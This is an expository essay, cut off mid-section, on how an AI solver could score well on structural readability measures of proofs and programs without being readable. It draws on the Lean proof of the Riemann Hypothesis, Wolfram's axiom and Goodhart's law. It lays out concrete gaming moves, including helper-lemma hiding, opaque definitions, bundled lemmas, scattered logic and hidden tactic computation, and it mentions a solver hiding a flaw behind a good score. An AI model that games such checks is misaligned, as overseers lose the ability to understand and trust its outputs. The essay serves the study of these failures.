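# How a capable AI could satisfy structural measures of readability without being readable

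## What structural readability measures are and why designers want them

A structural readability measure uses only the form of an output, such as a proof, program or engineering design, to score how easy it should be to read. The score might depend on the output's length, the number and size of its parts, or the number of bits it takes up in a fixed code. Nobody has to read the output to compute the score, so designers can use it as a readability proxy to train an AI system toward readable work without testing whether people understand the output or asking what they think of it. But a capable system could raise the score without making the output any easier to follow.

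A recent proof shows that a proof can be correct and still be far from readable. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, places all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function on a single line and limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, but no written proof. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the statement and the proof as correct and left the explanation of the proof's new ideas to mathematicians.

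That explanation has barely begun. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reported that nobody, including the author, could explain the proof from end to end. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were and put this proof last. Reading aids followed within days. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a 15-step account by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo and two prose reconstructions of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI systems did much of the work on the reconstructions, and no human had yet independently reviewed the whole.

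### What a proof assistant certifies

Lean is a proof assistant, which is software that lets a person or an AI system write a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, tests every step against fixed logical rules. The kernel is a checker, meaning that it confirms an output is correct without explaining it. The result doesn't depend on how the solver (the AI system that produced the proof) arrived at its steps.

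Kernels can contain bugs, and AI agents are good at finding them. In response, Lean now comes with four additional kernels, one of which, con-leche, has a formal proof of its own consistency relative to set theory (De Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). For the Riemann proof, Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Lean's kernel replayed all 175,187 modules without a rejection and that independent kernels also accepted the proof, which leaves little room for doubt about the logic.

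The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody intended. People still have to read the specification, the formal statement of what the output is supposed to achieve. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so setting all three bases to zero and the exponent to 3 gives a counterexample. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice the error. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom recently formalized, is much harder to inspect because its statement rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the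 sporadic groups.

Readers also learn nothing about any accompanying prose from a successful check of the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, for example, argue that the Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result OpenAI announced earlier in the autumn does not correspond to the written proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes their paper.

### Four senses of "readable"

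People who call a proof readable may mean that they can follow each step, grasp the idea, reuse it elsewhere, or spot an error. Proofs that mathematicians write for each other often allow all four, but a proof can allow some without the others.

Following each step means confirming that any given line follows from the ones before it. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2024), Weatherall and Wolfson discuss a related criterion, Easwaran's "transferability", which requires that a proof let readers reach the conclusion without relying on the author's word. Alpöge's library contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, roughly one for every 21 lines. That is too many for anyone to follow them all, though a patient specialist might well follow any one of them.

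Grasping the idea of a proof means being able to say why the argument works. The reading aid *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) compresses the proof into three sentences and a map of 14 components. Arithmetic supplies a one-sided bound on sums over primes, analysis turns the bound into a region without zeros, and a symmetry of the zeta function completes the argument. A reader can learn that outline without verifying any lemmas, or check every line and still not know why anyone would have tried the approach. In *Data for Mathematical Copilots*, Frieder, Bayer and colleagues recommend George Pólya's "motivated proof", which gives the reason for each step, as a remedy for collections of bare proofs.

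Reuse requires a reader to apply a method to another problem. The philosopher Yehuda Rav, whom Weatherall and Wolfson discuss, saw inventing such methods, tools and concepts as the essence of mathematics. A method can be reused before humans fully understand it. On 29 November, Axiom announced an extension of the Riemann argument to a wider family of zeta functions, though according to Root.cz it relies on three outside axioms that reviewers still have to compare with the published theorems.

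A reader can spot errors in an output if they would find a mistake were there one, and they may be able to do this for some parts but not others. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes a committee of five physicists who assessed an OpenAI proof about Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind three of the four fundamental forces. They checked that about a million lines of Lean addressed the right problem, but said of the accompanying 1,147 pages of ordinary prose, "we do not claim to fully understand". They could look for errors in the specification but, even with the text in English, had to leave the proof to the checker.

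Weatherall and Wolfson go further and argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to serve its purpose in mathematics, since some incorrect proofs have taught mathematicians a great deal. Their argument is philosophical and does not show how often each kind of reading fails, but it does mean that a designer who promises "readable" output should say which ability the reader is supposed to have.

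### Why designers avoid human ratings

A designer could ask people to rate outputs for clarity and train the solver on the ratings. But this rewards the system for learning what pleases readers, including what they notice, what they skip and which phrases reassure them. A good explanation raises the rating, but so does a persuasive one that explains nothing, and designers can't tell the two apart from the rating alone. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Tao says that bad writing used to reveal weak mathematicians and that AI "has broken that signal", because its proofs look convincing whether right or wrong. This is one expert's impression of current models and doesn't show that training on ratings caused the problem, but it suggests that readers' first reactions make a poor target. Ratings are also impractical for a proof as large as the Riemann proof, which no rater could read.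 A structural measure needs no raters or data about readers, so it suits proposals for restricted AI, in which designers confine a system to a technical domain and keep it from modelling humans.

There is also evidence in favour of structural measures. Tom Verhoeff, a retired mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, spent a year working with AI models on a sixty-year-old conjecture about permutations, and his first proof ran to around 150 pages and more than 100,000 lines of Lean. He then asked a newer model to start afresh, as IO+'s *How a mathematician watched AI grow from servant to grandmaster* (2026) recounts. Its proof divided the arrangements into structured blocks and connected them, and took fewer than 30 pages and around 35,000 lines. The shorter proof did go with a better idea, but it was short because of that idea, which did not come from training the model to write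 fewer lines.

### Three families of measure

The counting rules are simple. In the table, *y* stands for the output and *D* for the definitions it uses.

| Family | What it counts | Rule | What scores well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token length | Overall length | Number of tokens in *y* | Fewer tokens |
| Modularity | Parts and their size | Number of parts; tokens in each part | Many small parts |
| Modularity | Branches per part | 1 + number of decision points in the part | Few branches |
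| Modularity | Links between parts | Number of pairs in which one part cites another | Few links |
| Modularity | Reuse per part | Number of other parts that cite the part | Much reuse |
| Description length | Bits in a two-part code | L(*D*) + L(*y* given *D*) | Fewer bits |

A token is the smallest unit into which a fixed rule splits a text, such as a word, a symbol or a fragment of a word. Many projects count lines instead, and the result depends on which lines they include. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published two rewrites of the Riemann proof, one meant for readers and one meant to be short. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* gives about 300,000 lines of code for the readers' edition and about 76,000 for the short one, or 477,000 and 113,000 with comments and blank lines. A score based on total lines would therefore penalize the readers' edition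 for its documentation as well as its longer code.

Modularity is measured by several counts because a text can be well divided in one respect and badly in another. Alpöge's original archive averages just under 100 lines a file, which most programmers would consider tidy. Links and reuse also constrain each other, because every citation is a link for the citing part and a use for the cited part. Average links per part and average reuse per part are therefore always equal. A designer who wants few links and much reuse has to look at how the citations are spread, for instance by favouring a small set of shared parts that many others cite.

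A citation also doesn't show that the argument needed the cited part. When volunteers tried to remove everything in the archive that the final theorems did not use, their trimmed version never compiled, and they could cut only about 8 percent, while Sernau's short edition dropped more than 99 percent.

Description length is the number of bits needed to write an output in a fixed language or code. A token to which the code assigns probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so common tokens take fewer bits than rare ones. A two-part code counts the bits for the definitions as well as the bits for the text that uses them. If the definitions weren't counted, a solver could define the whole proof as a single symbol and report a length of one.

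Suppose a proof repeats a 40-token expression 12 times, which takes 480 tokens. Defining a one-token name for the expression takes 41 tokens, and using the name 12 times takes 12 more, for a total of 53. In general, giving a name of *n* tokens to an expression of *b* tokens that occurs *k* times shortens the text whenever (*k* − 1)*b* > (*k* + 1)*n*. A one-token name therefore shortens the text if the expression is longer than three tokens and occurs at least twice.

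Sernau's method, as he briefly describes it, is much like a search for a better two-part code. He expanded the definitions into one long flat proof, looked for simplifications across the old boundaries, and condensed the result into definitions again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments.

The score also depends on what the language already contains. The Riemann Hypothesis takes one word to state in Lean because Mathlib, Lean's community library, already defines it. According to Xena, a recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needed over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, which lacked the necessary definitions. The difference in length comes more from what Mathlib contains than from how difficult the two conjectures are.

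### Goodhart's law and the indifferent solver

All these measures were plausible before anyone optimized for them. Goodhart's law, from economics, is that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it becomes the target. Frieder and colleagues see a similar problem in AI mathematics benchmarks, which become less reliable as developers make high scores their main aim. They are concerned with mathematical ability, but the problem has the same structure for readability.

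Let C(*y*) = 1 when the checker accepts output *y*, let M(*y*) be the structural score, and let R(*y*) be readability in one of the four senses. The designer wants R, but the solver searches for an output with C(*y*) = 1 and the best M(*y*) it can find, without using R. The checker rules out wrong answers but still accepts a huge range of right ones, as the editions of 17 million, 300,000 and 76,000 lines show. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) cautions that the shorter code is not necessarily easy to understand. Sernau's group evidently agreed, since it published a separate edition for readers that is four times as long. This is the makers' own judgement, because no mathematician had read the new proof through when they released it.

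The open question is how R changes as optimization pressure on M increases, meaning as designers select or train the solver harder for the score. Readability might keep improving, level off, or improve and then fall. Theorems on imperfect objectives settle parts of this question under stated assumptions, and the rest requires experiments.

A solver can satisfy structural measures with unreadable output even if it isn't trying to confuse anyone. An indifferent solver takes whichever accepted output scores best, and nothing in its objective penalises unreadability. A motivated solver has a reason to be obscure, for example because a clear program would expose a flaw it benefits from hiding. Defences against a motivated solver have to account for the possibility that it will search for the particular obscurity that defeats a particular reviewer. The Lean Language Reference addresses something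 close to this case by classing unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommending its strictest checks for them. But structural measures can fail even with an indifferent solver, so evidence that a system has no wish to deceive is not enough to justify relying on them.

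## How unreadable output can score well on each measure

Every structural measure counts some features of an output and leaves out others, so a solver can improve its score by moving material to where the measure doesn't count it. Six such moves are simple enough to work out by hand. A designer who notices one can usually repair the measure, but the repair tends to fix only part of the problem or allow another move. Numerical examples without a source are illustrations.

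### Length of the main proof

Suppose the score is the number of tokens in the proof of the main theorem, and the solver has a correct proof of 5,000 tokens. It can copy the theorem's statement into a helper lemma, put the whole proof there, and prove the theorem by citing the lemma. The main proof is now one token long, but the reader still has to read the 5,000 tokens in the lemma.

Very short proofs of this kind also appear in libraries that people wrote without trying to score well on any measure. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) compared the number of tokens in the text of each Mathlib entry with the number of primitive terms left after recursively replacing every reference with its contents. One entry about vector bundles takes 7 tokens and expands to about 10⁴⁸ primitive terms. A theorem about smooth functions takes 9 tokens and expands to 2 ×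 10⁵⁴. Such entries are useful because they restate or specialize deep results for convenience, but a reader can't tell from their length how much other material they depend on.

The obvious fix is to count the tokens in helpers too. If the theorem's statement takes 30 tokens, moving the proof into a lemma then adds 31 tokens to the total instead of taking 4,999 off the score. But the designer still has to decide which helpers belong to the solver, since nobody would count all of Mathlib towards a proof's length. If the solver can add lemmas to a shared library, and designers score later proofs against the enlarged library, each helper's full length counts only once, and citing it in later proofs adds almost nothing to their scores. The solver can also still choose what the helpers contain.

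### Two-part codes and opaque definitions

A two-part code charges for the definitions a solver chooses, so the code also decides which definitions are worth having. If introducing a one-token name takes *h* tokens of overhead, such as a keyword and the name itself, then by the same calculation as in the earlier 40-token example, naming a fragment of *s* tokens that occurs *n* times saves

*ns* − (*s* + *h* + *n*) tokens.

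With *s* = 6 and *h* = 2, naming a fragment that occurs three times saves 18 − 11 = 7 tokens, whether or not the fragment means anything. Three unrelated estimates might happen to contain the same combination of constants, and naming that combination would produce an opaque definition, one that shortens the text but matches no concept a reader can grasp or reuse. If a six-token step carries the idea of the proof, a mathematician might well state it as a lemma so that readers notice it. But if the step occurs only once, the lemma takes nine tokens instead of six, so removing the lemma improves the score. Naming any fragment used once adds *h* + 1 tokens, however long the fragment is.

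Scoring a library only on its length would penalize much of human-written mathematics. Asher and Pellegrino (2026), in *Lean Census*, counted how often the declarations in several Lean libraries use one another, and found that declarations used exactly once within the library make up 31 percent of Mathlib's text. People outside Mathlib use some of these too, so the count understates their value. But a solver scored this way could save tokens by moving nearly all of them into the proofs that cite them.

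Researchers have deliberately used saved length as a stand-in for the quality of a definition. In *Automated Proof Compression by Invention of New Definitions* (2010), Vyskočil, Stanovský and Urban set out to make machine-found proofs easier for mathematicians to read. They noted that it is hard to say what makes a definition mathematically plausible, so they used an easier measure, the reduction in a proof's weight, which by default is its number of symbols. The score counts the weight of the definition as well as that of the shortened proof. The algorithm adds the definition that reduces the total most, rewrites the proof with it, and repeats until no new definition helps. Later definitions can contain earlier ones, so opaque definitions can build on one another.

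Their own toy case shows how arithmetic alone can determine which concept is best. The input is a function *f* applied *n* times to a constant, and every definition must have the form "apply *f* *m* times". By their formula, 100 applications weigh 101 as written, and the best definition, "apply *f* ten times", reduces the total to 25. With 99 applications, the ten-fold definition gives a total of 33, while the best choices, nine-fold and eleven-fold, each give 25. The function is the same in both cases, but the best definition changes because 99 is divisible by 9 and 11 but not by 10.

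A designer can fix part of this by counting bits instead of tokens. No code can shorten many strings by much, because there are too few short descriptions. Fewer than one in 500 strings of a given length has a description ten or more bits shorter. In a proper bit code, each name therefore takes enough bits that naming a random repeat rarely lowers the total. But some repeats are neither random nor related to the idea of the proof, such as boilerplate that the format requires or a roundabout construction that the solver habitually uses. A solver that writes every line of a long proof will repeat its habits throughout, and naming them will lower the bit count.

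*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that learns libraries of reusable functions. Its compression step minimizes the size of a new function plus the size of all the programs rewritten to use it, which is a two-part code. The step returned functions with labels such as "fn_42", and a language model given these functions became measurably worse at solving programming tasks. Grand and colleagues suspected that rewriting the example programs with anonymous functions had obfuscated them, so they had a language model write a readable name and description for each function. The reader in this experiment was a model rather than a person, but "fn_42" matched any vowel, a concept familiar to human readers too. The function changed from a hindrance to a help once it had a readable name, although either name counts as one token when measuring program size.

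### Reuse counts and overloaded lemmas

Reuse looks like a better sign of a meaningful definition than saved length, because a fact that many proofs depend on is probably worth knowing. Software engineers have long counted how many modules use a given module, and Asher and Pellegrino apply the same count to lemmas.

Suppose ten parts of a proof each cite one of five lemmas, so average reuse is 2. The solver joins the five statements with "and" and proves them as one lemma. All ten parts now cite that lemma, and average reuse rises to 10, but a reader who looks up the citation finds five facts, four of them irrelevant. Merging lemmas can also improve a score that rewards having few links. If instead only five parts cite the lemmas, each using two of them, the merger cuts the links from ten to five.

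The solver can evade a rule against such bundles. Asher and Pellegrino describe the software engineers' notion of cohesion, how closely the contents of one module belong together, and note that a lemma stating a single fact is fully cohesive. A designer might therefore forbid "and" in the statement of a lemma. But the solver can number the five facts and state that "P(*i*) holds for every *i* from 1 to 5", which is formally a single statement with no "and", and put the meaning of P in each case in a definition elsewhere.

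Closing each loophole of this sort doesn't settle what counts as one fact. Addition is associative and commutative, and adding zero changes nothing. These are three facts, but mathematicians also combine them into the single statement that the numbers form a commutative monoid under addition. They consider this an excellent abstraction because the same three facts hold for many other structures. An overloaded lemma can have the same form. The monoid is worth having because people use its three laws together in many settings, and nobody can tell that from the statement alone.

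A designer could instead ask for a reuse pattern like that of a good human library. Asher and Pellegrino recommend looking at the whole distribution, because a few declarations are used everywhere and most are used rarely, which makes an average uninformative. This would expose a library that consisted only of giant bundles, but a solver could still merge some lemmas and split others until its distribution matched the human one. Asher and Pellegrino propose their statistics as a description of libraries, not as a training target. They haven't yet tested whether the statistics change as they should when a library is refactored, and they leave open whether the statistics match what maintainers mean by quality.

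### Branch counts and scattered logic

Measures of part size create the opposite incentive, to split the output into smaller parts. Cyclomatic complexity, the count of branches per part listed earlier, is a standard measure for programs. A function that makes 20 tests has complexity 21, which most style guides would reject. The solver can cut it into 20 functions, each with complexity 2, that make one test and then call the next function.

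The program still makes 20 tests. If they are independent of each other, there are 2²⁰ possible paths through them, a little over a million, both before and after the split. The reader could previously see all the tests on one page, but now has to follow up to 19 calls. If the functions also store intermediate results in shared variables, the reader can't tell what the seventeenth function does without knowing what the first sixteen stored.

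Adding the scores instead of taking the largest doesn't help. The total is 40 for the split version and 21 for the original, so a solver trained to lower it would merge everything into one function. Counting links between functions doesn't catch the split either, because each function in the chain calls at most one other. If a designer also counts shared variables, the solver can pack them all into one record and pass that along, so that every function has a single argument. Counting the record's fields encourages the solver to replace them with one list, which leaves the functions as dependent on each other as they were at the start.

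When software engineers recommended modules, they meant that each module should hide one design decision behind a small interface, an idea Asher and Pellegrino trace to David Parnas. Their example is the real numbers in Mathlib. Mathlib builds them from Cauchy sequences, whose terms get arbitrarily close to each other, but outside a few files it uses only general properties such as the rules of arithmetic and completeness. A reader can work with the real numbers without knowing how they were constructed, and Mathlib's maintainers could replace the construction without disturbing the rest. The 20 functions in the chain hide nothing from each other, even though their sizes and links look better than those of many well-designed programs.

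Proofs can be split in the same unhelpful way. Asher and Pellegrino found that at least half of the text in Atlas and CSLib Frontier, two AI-written Lean libraries, is in declarations used exactly once. Most of these declarations belong to chains that divide a proof into steps rather than into parts other proofs could share. Nothing suggests that anyone trained the systems on a modularity score, but the libraries show that a proof can be split into small named pieces and still contain little that anyone can reuse.

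### Token counts and dense notation

Most length measures give every symbol the same weight. *Proof Simplification and Automated Theorem Proving* (2018) gives the associative law, (*x* ∗ *y*) ∗ *z* = *x* ∗ (*y* ∗ *z*), a weight of 11, one for each occurrence of a variable, operation or equals sign. It suggests measuring a proof's simplicity by the maximum or average weight of its lines. If the solver defines a symbol for associativity, the law shrinks to two tokens, the symbol and the operation, and any algebraist would welcome the abbreviation.

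The same operation can also remove the reason for a step. Vyskočil and colleagues consider a proof that goes from "*a* or *b*" and "not *a*" to "*b*", which is easy to follow. If the solver defines *d* to mean "*a* or *b*", the lines become "*d*", "not *a*" and "*b*". The text is shorter, but the conclusion no longer visibly follows. Vyskočil and colleagues acknowledge that the result is no longer strictly a proof in the original system, and they treat each step as a "macro-inference" that expands the definitions, makes the original inference and abbreviates the result again. A computer can do this instantly, but a human reader has to do it at every line until the definitions become familiar.

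Because the problem arises when new symbols carry no penalty, a designer might penalize each symbol more as the vocabulary grows. Identifying one of *N* equally likely symbols takes log₂ *N* bits, which is about 10 bits for a vocabulary of 1,000 symbols and about 20 for a million. A vocabulary a thousand times larger therefore only doubles the penalty per symbol. Yet one symbol can replace a 40-token expression, which would take about 400 bits even with the smaller vocabulary. The solver's definitions also add bits, but each definition counts only once, so it adds little per use if the symbol occurs often. The penalty therefore removes abbreviations that save little and leaves the densest ones.

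If the measure counts every character, the solver would score better by keeping the label "fn_42", which has 5 characters, than by using "vowel_regex", the name that replaced it, which has 11. Leaving names out of the count would remove this penalty, but the solver would still have no reason to choose good ones.

Neither charge measures how many unfamiliar symbols a reader can keep in mind. Aksenov and colleagues make a related point, that definitions in human mathematics have to mark out useful landmarks without overtaxing people's memory. In Mathlib, the fully expanded length of an entry roughly doubles with each layer of definitions, and some entries sit on about 300 layers. Mathematicians cope because they don't expand a concept once they have learned it. Dense notation is therefore harmless, even helpful, when readers know the symbols or will meet them often enough to learn them. But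 a solver can introduce thousands of symbols that readers don't know and won't meet often enough to learn, and the count will be the same as if the symbols were familiar.

### Automation and hidden computation

In Lean, a tactic is a command that builds part of a proof, often by searching for it. For example, the command "simp" tells Lean to look for a chain of known facts that simplifies the goal. Aksenov and colleagues counted a tactic call as a single token, however many references it generates internally, because they wanted to measure mathematical content rather than the workings of the automation. This is reasonable for describing an existing human-written library. But if the measure were used as a training target, it would reward a solver for moving as much of the argument as possible from the text into the checker's computation.

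For example, a theorem might state that no assignment of true and false to 20 variables satisfies a certain formula. A good proof would show which of the formula's requirements conflict. A command that tries all 2²⁰ assignments (just over a million) is also correct, and it scores better because it takes only a few tokens, but the reader learns nothing from it except that no assignment works.

The repair is to measure the expanded proof, which includes every step the tactic generated. But this also penalizes automation that readers like. Most people are happy to let a computer rearrange an equation, and the expanded version of a routine simplification can be longer than the argument it belongs to. A solver can also evade this measure by proving that some procedure always gives correct answers and then telling the kernel to run it. The expanded proof stays short because it contains the instruction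 to run the procedure but not the steps of the calculation. To catch this, the designer would have to penalize the checker's running time, which would also penalize legitimate long calculations. The experiments on shortened proofs, discussed later, include measurements of this tradeoff between length and checking time.

### The argument that compression is comprehension

All six moves concern imperfect ways of measuring length or structure. Someone might accept them and still believe that a good enough measure of description length would favour understanding, because you can't find a very short description of something without learning how it works. This view has a long history and distinguished defenders.

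*Conceptual Complexity and Algorithmic Information* traces the idea that understanding is compression to Leibniz. Some equation passes through any finite set of points on a graph, so the existence of an equation explains nothing. A real law has to be simple, and an explanation has to be more compact than the facts it explains. Gregory Chaitin made this precise in *On the intelligibility of the universe* (2002). A theory is a program that calculates observations, the complexity of the observations is the size of the smallest such program, and to comprehend them is to compress them. In an interview with Mind Matters News, Chaitin recalled that Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the same field, cared mainly about prediction, while he himself wanted to know whether a string of bits had any structure. Jürgen Schmidhuber later extended the idea to curiosity and proposed that learners find data interesting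 while they are getting better at compressing them.

The argument rests on the counting fact that limits bit codes. Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. If a solver finds a much shorter one, the string must contain some regularity that the description uses. The shortest description would have to use every regularity that saves space. On this view, an opaque definition is a sign that the solver hasn't finished compressing. With more pressure to compress, the solver would replace coincidental definitions with ones that capture the real structure, which is what readers want.

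Aksenov and colleagues provide the best current evidence for mathematics. They start with place notation. With a symbol for each power of ten, anyone can write every number up to 999 using at most 27 symbols (nine hundreds, nine tens and nine ones), and allowing nine more symbols extends the range tenfold. A few well-chosen names therefore make numbers much shorter to write. This works because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. For arbitrary strings, where order does matter, they prove that even far more names shorten the worst cases by at most a constant factor.

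Definitions greatly shorten the formal mathematics in Mathlib, though one might expect them to help very little because formal proofs are strings of symbols in a definite order. Across roughly 460,000 entries, the median length of an entry's own text stays between about 50 and 120 tokens at almost every depth, while its length when expanded into primitive terms grows exponentially with depth. One entry in algebraic geometry would expand to about 10¹⁰⁴ primitive terms. Aksenov and colleagues conclude that the mathematics people discover and value is a small, unusually compressible part of all possible valid deductions.

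If Aksenov and colleagues are right, what people understand is compressible. A designer who rewards compression needs the converse to hold, that people understand what compresses well. The Mathlib data can't show this because people wrote the library and chose its definitions. Aksenov and colleagues suggest measuring how interesting a theorem is by the length of its proof relative to its statement, and then describe how to game the measure. The statement that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than some gigantic number *k* takes very few symbols, but any proof of that statement has a length at least on the order of √*k*. A solver could produce such theorems indefinitely and get enormous scores for logical curiosities. They also warn that rewarding compression could push a system towards abstraction for its own sake.

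The thesis has a more basic problem if "description" can mean any program. For every theorem, a short program can find a proof by checking all possible proofs in order of length and stopping at the first that works. This program, which is the search tactic in its purest form, has a fixed size apart from the theorem's statement. The proof it finds therefore has a description barely longer than the statement, even if the proof runs to ten million lines, and that description contains no explanation.

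Defenders can respond by allowing only descriptions that work through definitions, as Aksenov and colleagues do. They give the example of π, whose digits can be computed by a short program but can't be compressed by any known scheme of naming repeated patterns. Definitions are more limited than programs, and expanding them takes little computation, so if definitions compress a proof well, there can't be a vast search hidden in the short version. This leaves open whether such compression leads to understanding.

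### Wolfram's axiom

Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false, provides a test. In 2000 Stephen Wolfram found that all its laws follow from a single axiom with a single operation. Wolfram, in *Logic, Explainability and the Future of Understanding* (2018), writes it as

((*p*·*q*)·*r*)·(*p*·((*p*·*r*)·*p*)) = *r*

The dot can stand for Nand, which is false when both inputs are true and true otherwise. Confirming that Nand obeys the axiom is easy, because three variables allow only eight cases. Showing that the axiom implies everything else in Boolean algebra is difficult, and the only known proofs come from machines. Wolfram first printed one in a book, across two pages of 4-point type. According to the Wolfram Data Repository's *Proof of Wolfram's Axiom for Boolean Algebra*, the proof derives three standard axioms from the new one, and each step inserts an axiom or an earlier lemma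 essentially by matching patterns.

In *Who Can Understand the Proof?* (2025), Wolfram reports that in 25 years nobody, himself included, has made much progress in understanding one computer-generated proof. The version he now uses has 307 steps, and some of its lemmas contain 60 symbols. One line of code in his company's software generates it, so the proof has a very short description.

Wolfram then tries to make the proof comprehensible using methods that would improve its score on a structural measure. Much of his analysis concerns the part that proves commutativity, *a*·*b* = *b*·*a*. This part takes 104 steps with intermediate lemmas, but 83,314 steps from the axiom alone, with intermediate expressions that grow to a size of 63,245. The lemmas shorten the argument by a factor of about 800, entirely through the kind of sharing that Aksenov and colleagues consider characteristic of human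 mathematics, but Wolfram still finds the 104 steps hard to understand.

He lists the subexpressions that occur most often in the lemmas and concludes that introducing notation for them would neither compress the proof much nor make it easier to follow.

A reuse count can also favor lemmas that are hard to read. Wolfram generated proofs of 1,341 small theorems from the axiom. Together they use about 200,000 lemmas, of which only about 1,200 are distinct, so the average lemma appears in well over 100 proofs. Forty-nine appear in every proof. A reuse count would rank these highest, but many of them are among the longest lemmas in the collection. They come from applying the axiom to itself at the start of each proof, and shorter lemmas follow from them.

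When Wolfram allows all 49 as extra axioms, the proof of commutativity drops from 104 steps to 51 lemmas but doesn't seem to become easier to understand. In another case he adds two selected lemmas, one of them commutativity, and a proof shrinks from 56 steps to 18 and then to 9, but he still calls the steps "remarkably hard to follow".

The compression in these examples is real, since every proof relies on the 49 shared lemmas, and a solver that found them would have learned something true about the axiom. But a real pattern need not match any concept the reader already has. Apart from commutativity, even the lemmas that lead directly to the most others don't seem to have appeared in the literature, and when Wolfram asked language models to connect the lemmas to known theorems, none of the suggestions quite fitted.

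In the theory of description length, changing the programming language changes the size of the smallest program for something by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages. The constant becomes insignificant in theorems about ever longer strings, but translating could be most of the work for a reader faced with one proof. If the solver's definitions form one language and the reader's concepts another, the translator is everything the reader would have to learn before the short version made sense, and a score calculated in the solver's language leaves it out.

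Wolfram's test has limits. He alone judged whether the shorter proofs were easier, and he didn't ask readers to solve problems with them. His software also doesn't find the shortest proofs. For one large group of lemmas that he knew could be proved in two steps, it most often produced four-step proofs. A defender of compression could therefore say that the right abstraction exists and that a better search would find it. Wolfram thinks this unlikely but doesn't rule it out, and he notes that mathematicians have often found such abstractions given enough time, sometimes centuries. Still, his examples show that a proof can become several times shorter, or even hundreds of times shorter, without becoming understandable. This matters to a designer, who has to stop training at some point even though nobody can compute the shortest possible description or confirm that a solver has reached it.

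### Where compression still helps

Compression is still nearly necessary for readability. Nobody could follow a proof of commutativity written as 83,314 applications of one axiom, and an output full of duplicated passages is harder to read than one that states each fact once. A description-length score is therefore a reliable way to reject some unreadable output, although a good score doesn't guarantee readability.

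The argument for compression is also stronger when a definition has to be useful on many different problems, because a pattern that repeats by accident in one proof is unlikely to recur across a hundred unrelated ones. Wolfram points out that one could always "abstract" his proof by introducing a single symbol for the whole thing, and that a real abstraction has to span many examples. Chaitin likewise describes explaining many facts with few assumptions. Wolfram's 49 lemmas would have met this requirement, since they recur in more than a thousand proofs, but all of those proofs start from the same strange axiom.

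The vowel pattern in *LILO* is the most encouraging case. Grand and colleagues applied their compression step to programs for text-editing tasks, such as replacing the vowels in a word. The step extracted the five-way choice among *a*, *e*, *i*, *o* and *u*, which a blind search would have had to find among 26⁵ (almost 12 million) combinations. Other functions then built on it, including one that defined consonants as anything that isn't a vowel. The step was given no definition of a vowel, but it extracted one because people think in terms of vowels and the tasks reflected that.

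Compression is thus most likely to recover human concepts from material that people have shaped. A solver working alone on a new theorem provides no such material. It writes the proof, invents the definitions and produces the repetition that lets those definitions shorten the proof, so further compression may only produce a more compact version of its own way of working.

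## What theorems on imperfect objectives imply for readability measures

Among ordinary proofs, shorter ones may well be easier to read, and a designer who tested this on readers could find a good correlation. The correlation fails for the outputs constructed above, but the constructions don't show whether a solver trained for brevity would produce such outputs. Several theorems about imperfect objectives in general address when a correlation still holds under optimization, though proofs and programs only partly meet their assumptions.

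### Four ways a correlation can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which Garrabrant first set out in the post *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

Regressional Goodhart arises because selecting for a high score also selects for the error in it. A proof may be short because its idea is clear, or because Mathlib already contains the lemma it needs. The shortest of many proofs is probably short for both reasons, so it will be less readable than its length suggests. It is still the best choice if the designer can see only length. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions whether this belongs under Goodhart's law, since every imperfect measure has some unavoidable error.

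In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes outputs beyond the range in which anyone observed the correlation between the measure and readability. Cutting a proof from 60 lines to 40 may remove clutter, but further cuts, such as from 10 lines to 5, may remove steps the reader needs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens regressional Goodhart to interpolating within data and extremal Goodhart to extrapolating beyond it, and describes the extremal variant as harder to anticipate.

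Causal Goodhart occurs when improving the score on a measure doesn't advance the goal. Verhoeff's second proof was short because it used a better idea, but shortening a proof doesn't supply a better idea. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example. Informative answers tend to be long, but training for length produces longer answers that are no better. Garrabrant points out that this problem disappears if the designer only chooses among finished outputs. Picking the shortest of 1,000 finished proofs avoids it, but training a solver to shorten its proofs does not.

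Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goal. A motivated solver could hide a flaw in a program and then raise the program's structural score so that the designer picks it. The other three mechanisms operate even when the solver is indifferent.

### Choosing the best of 1,000 candidates

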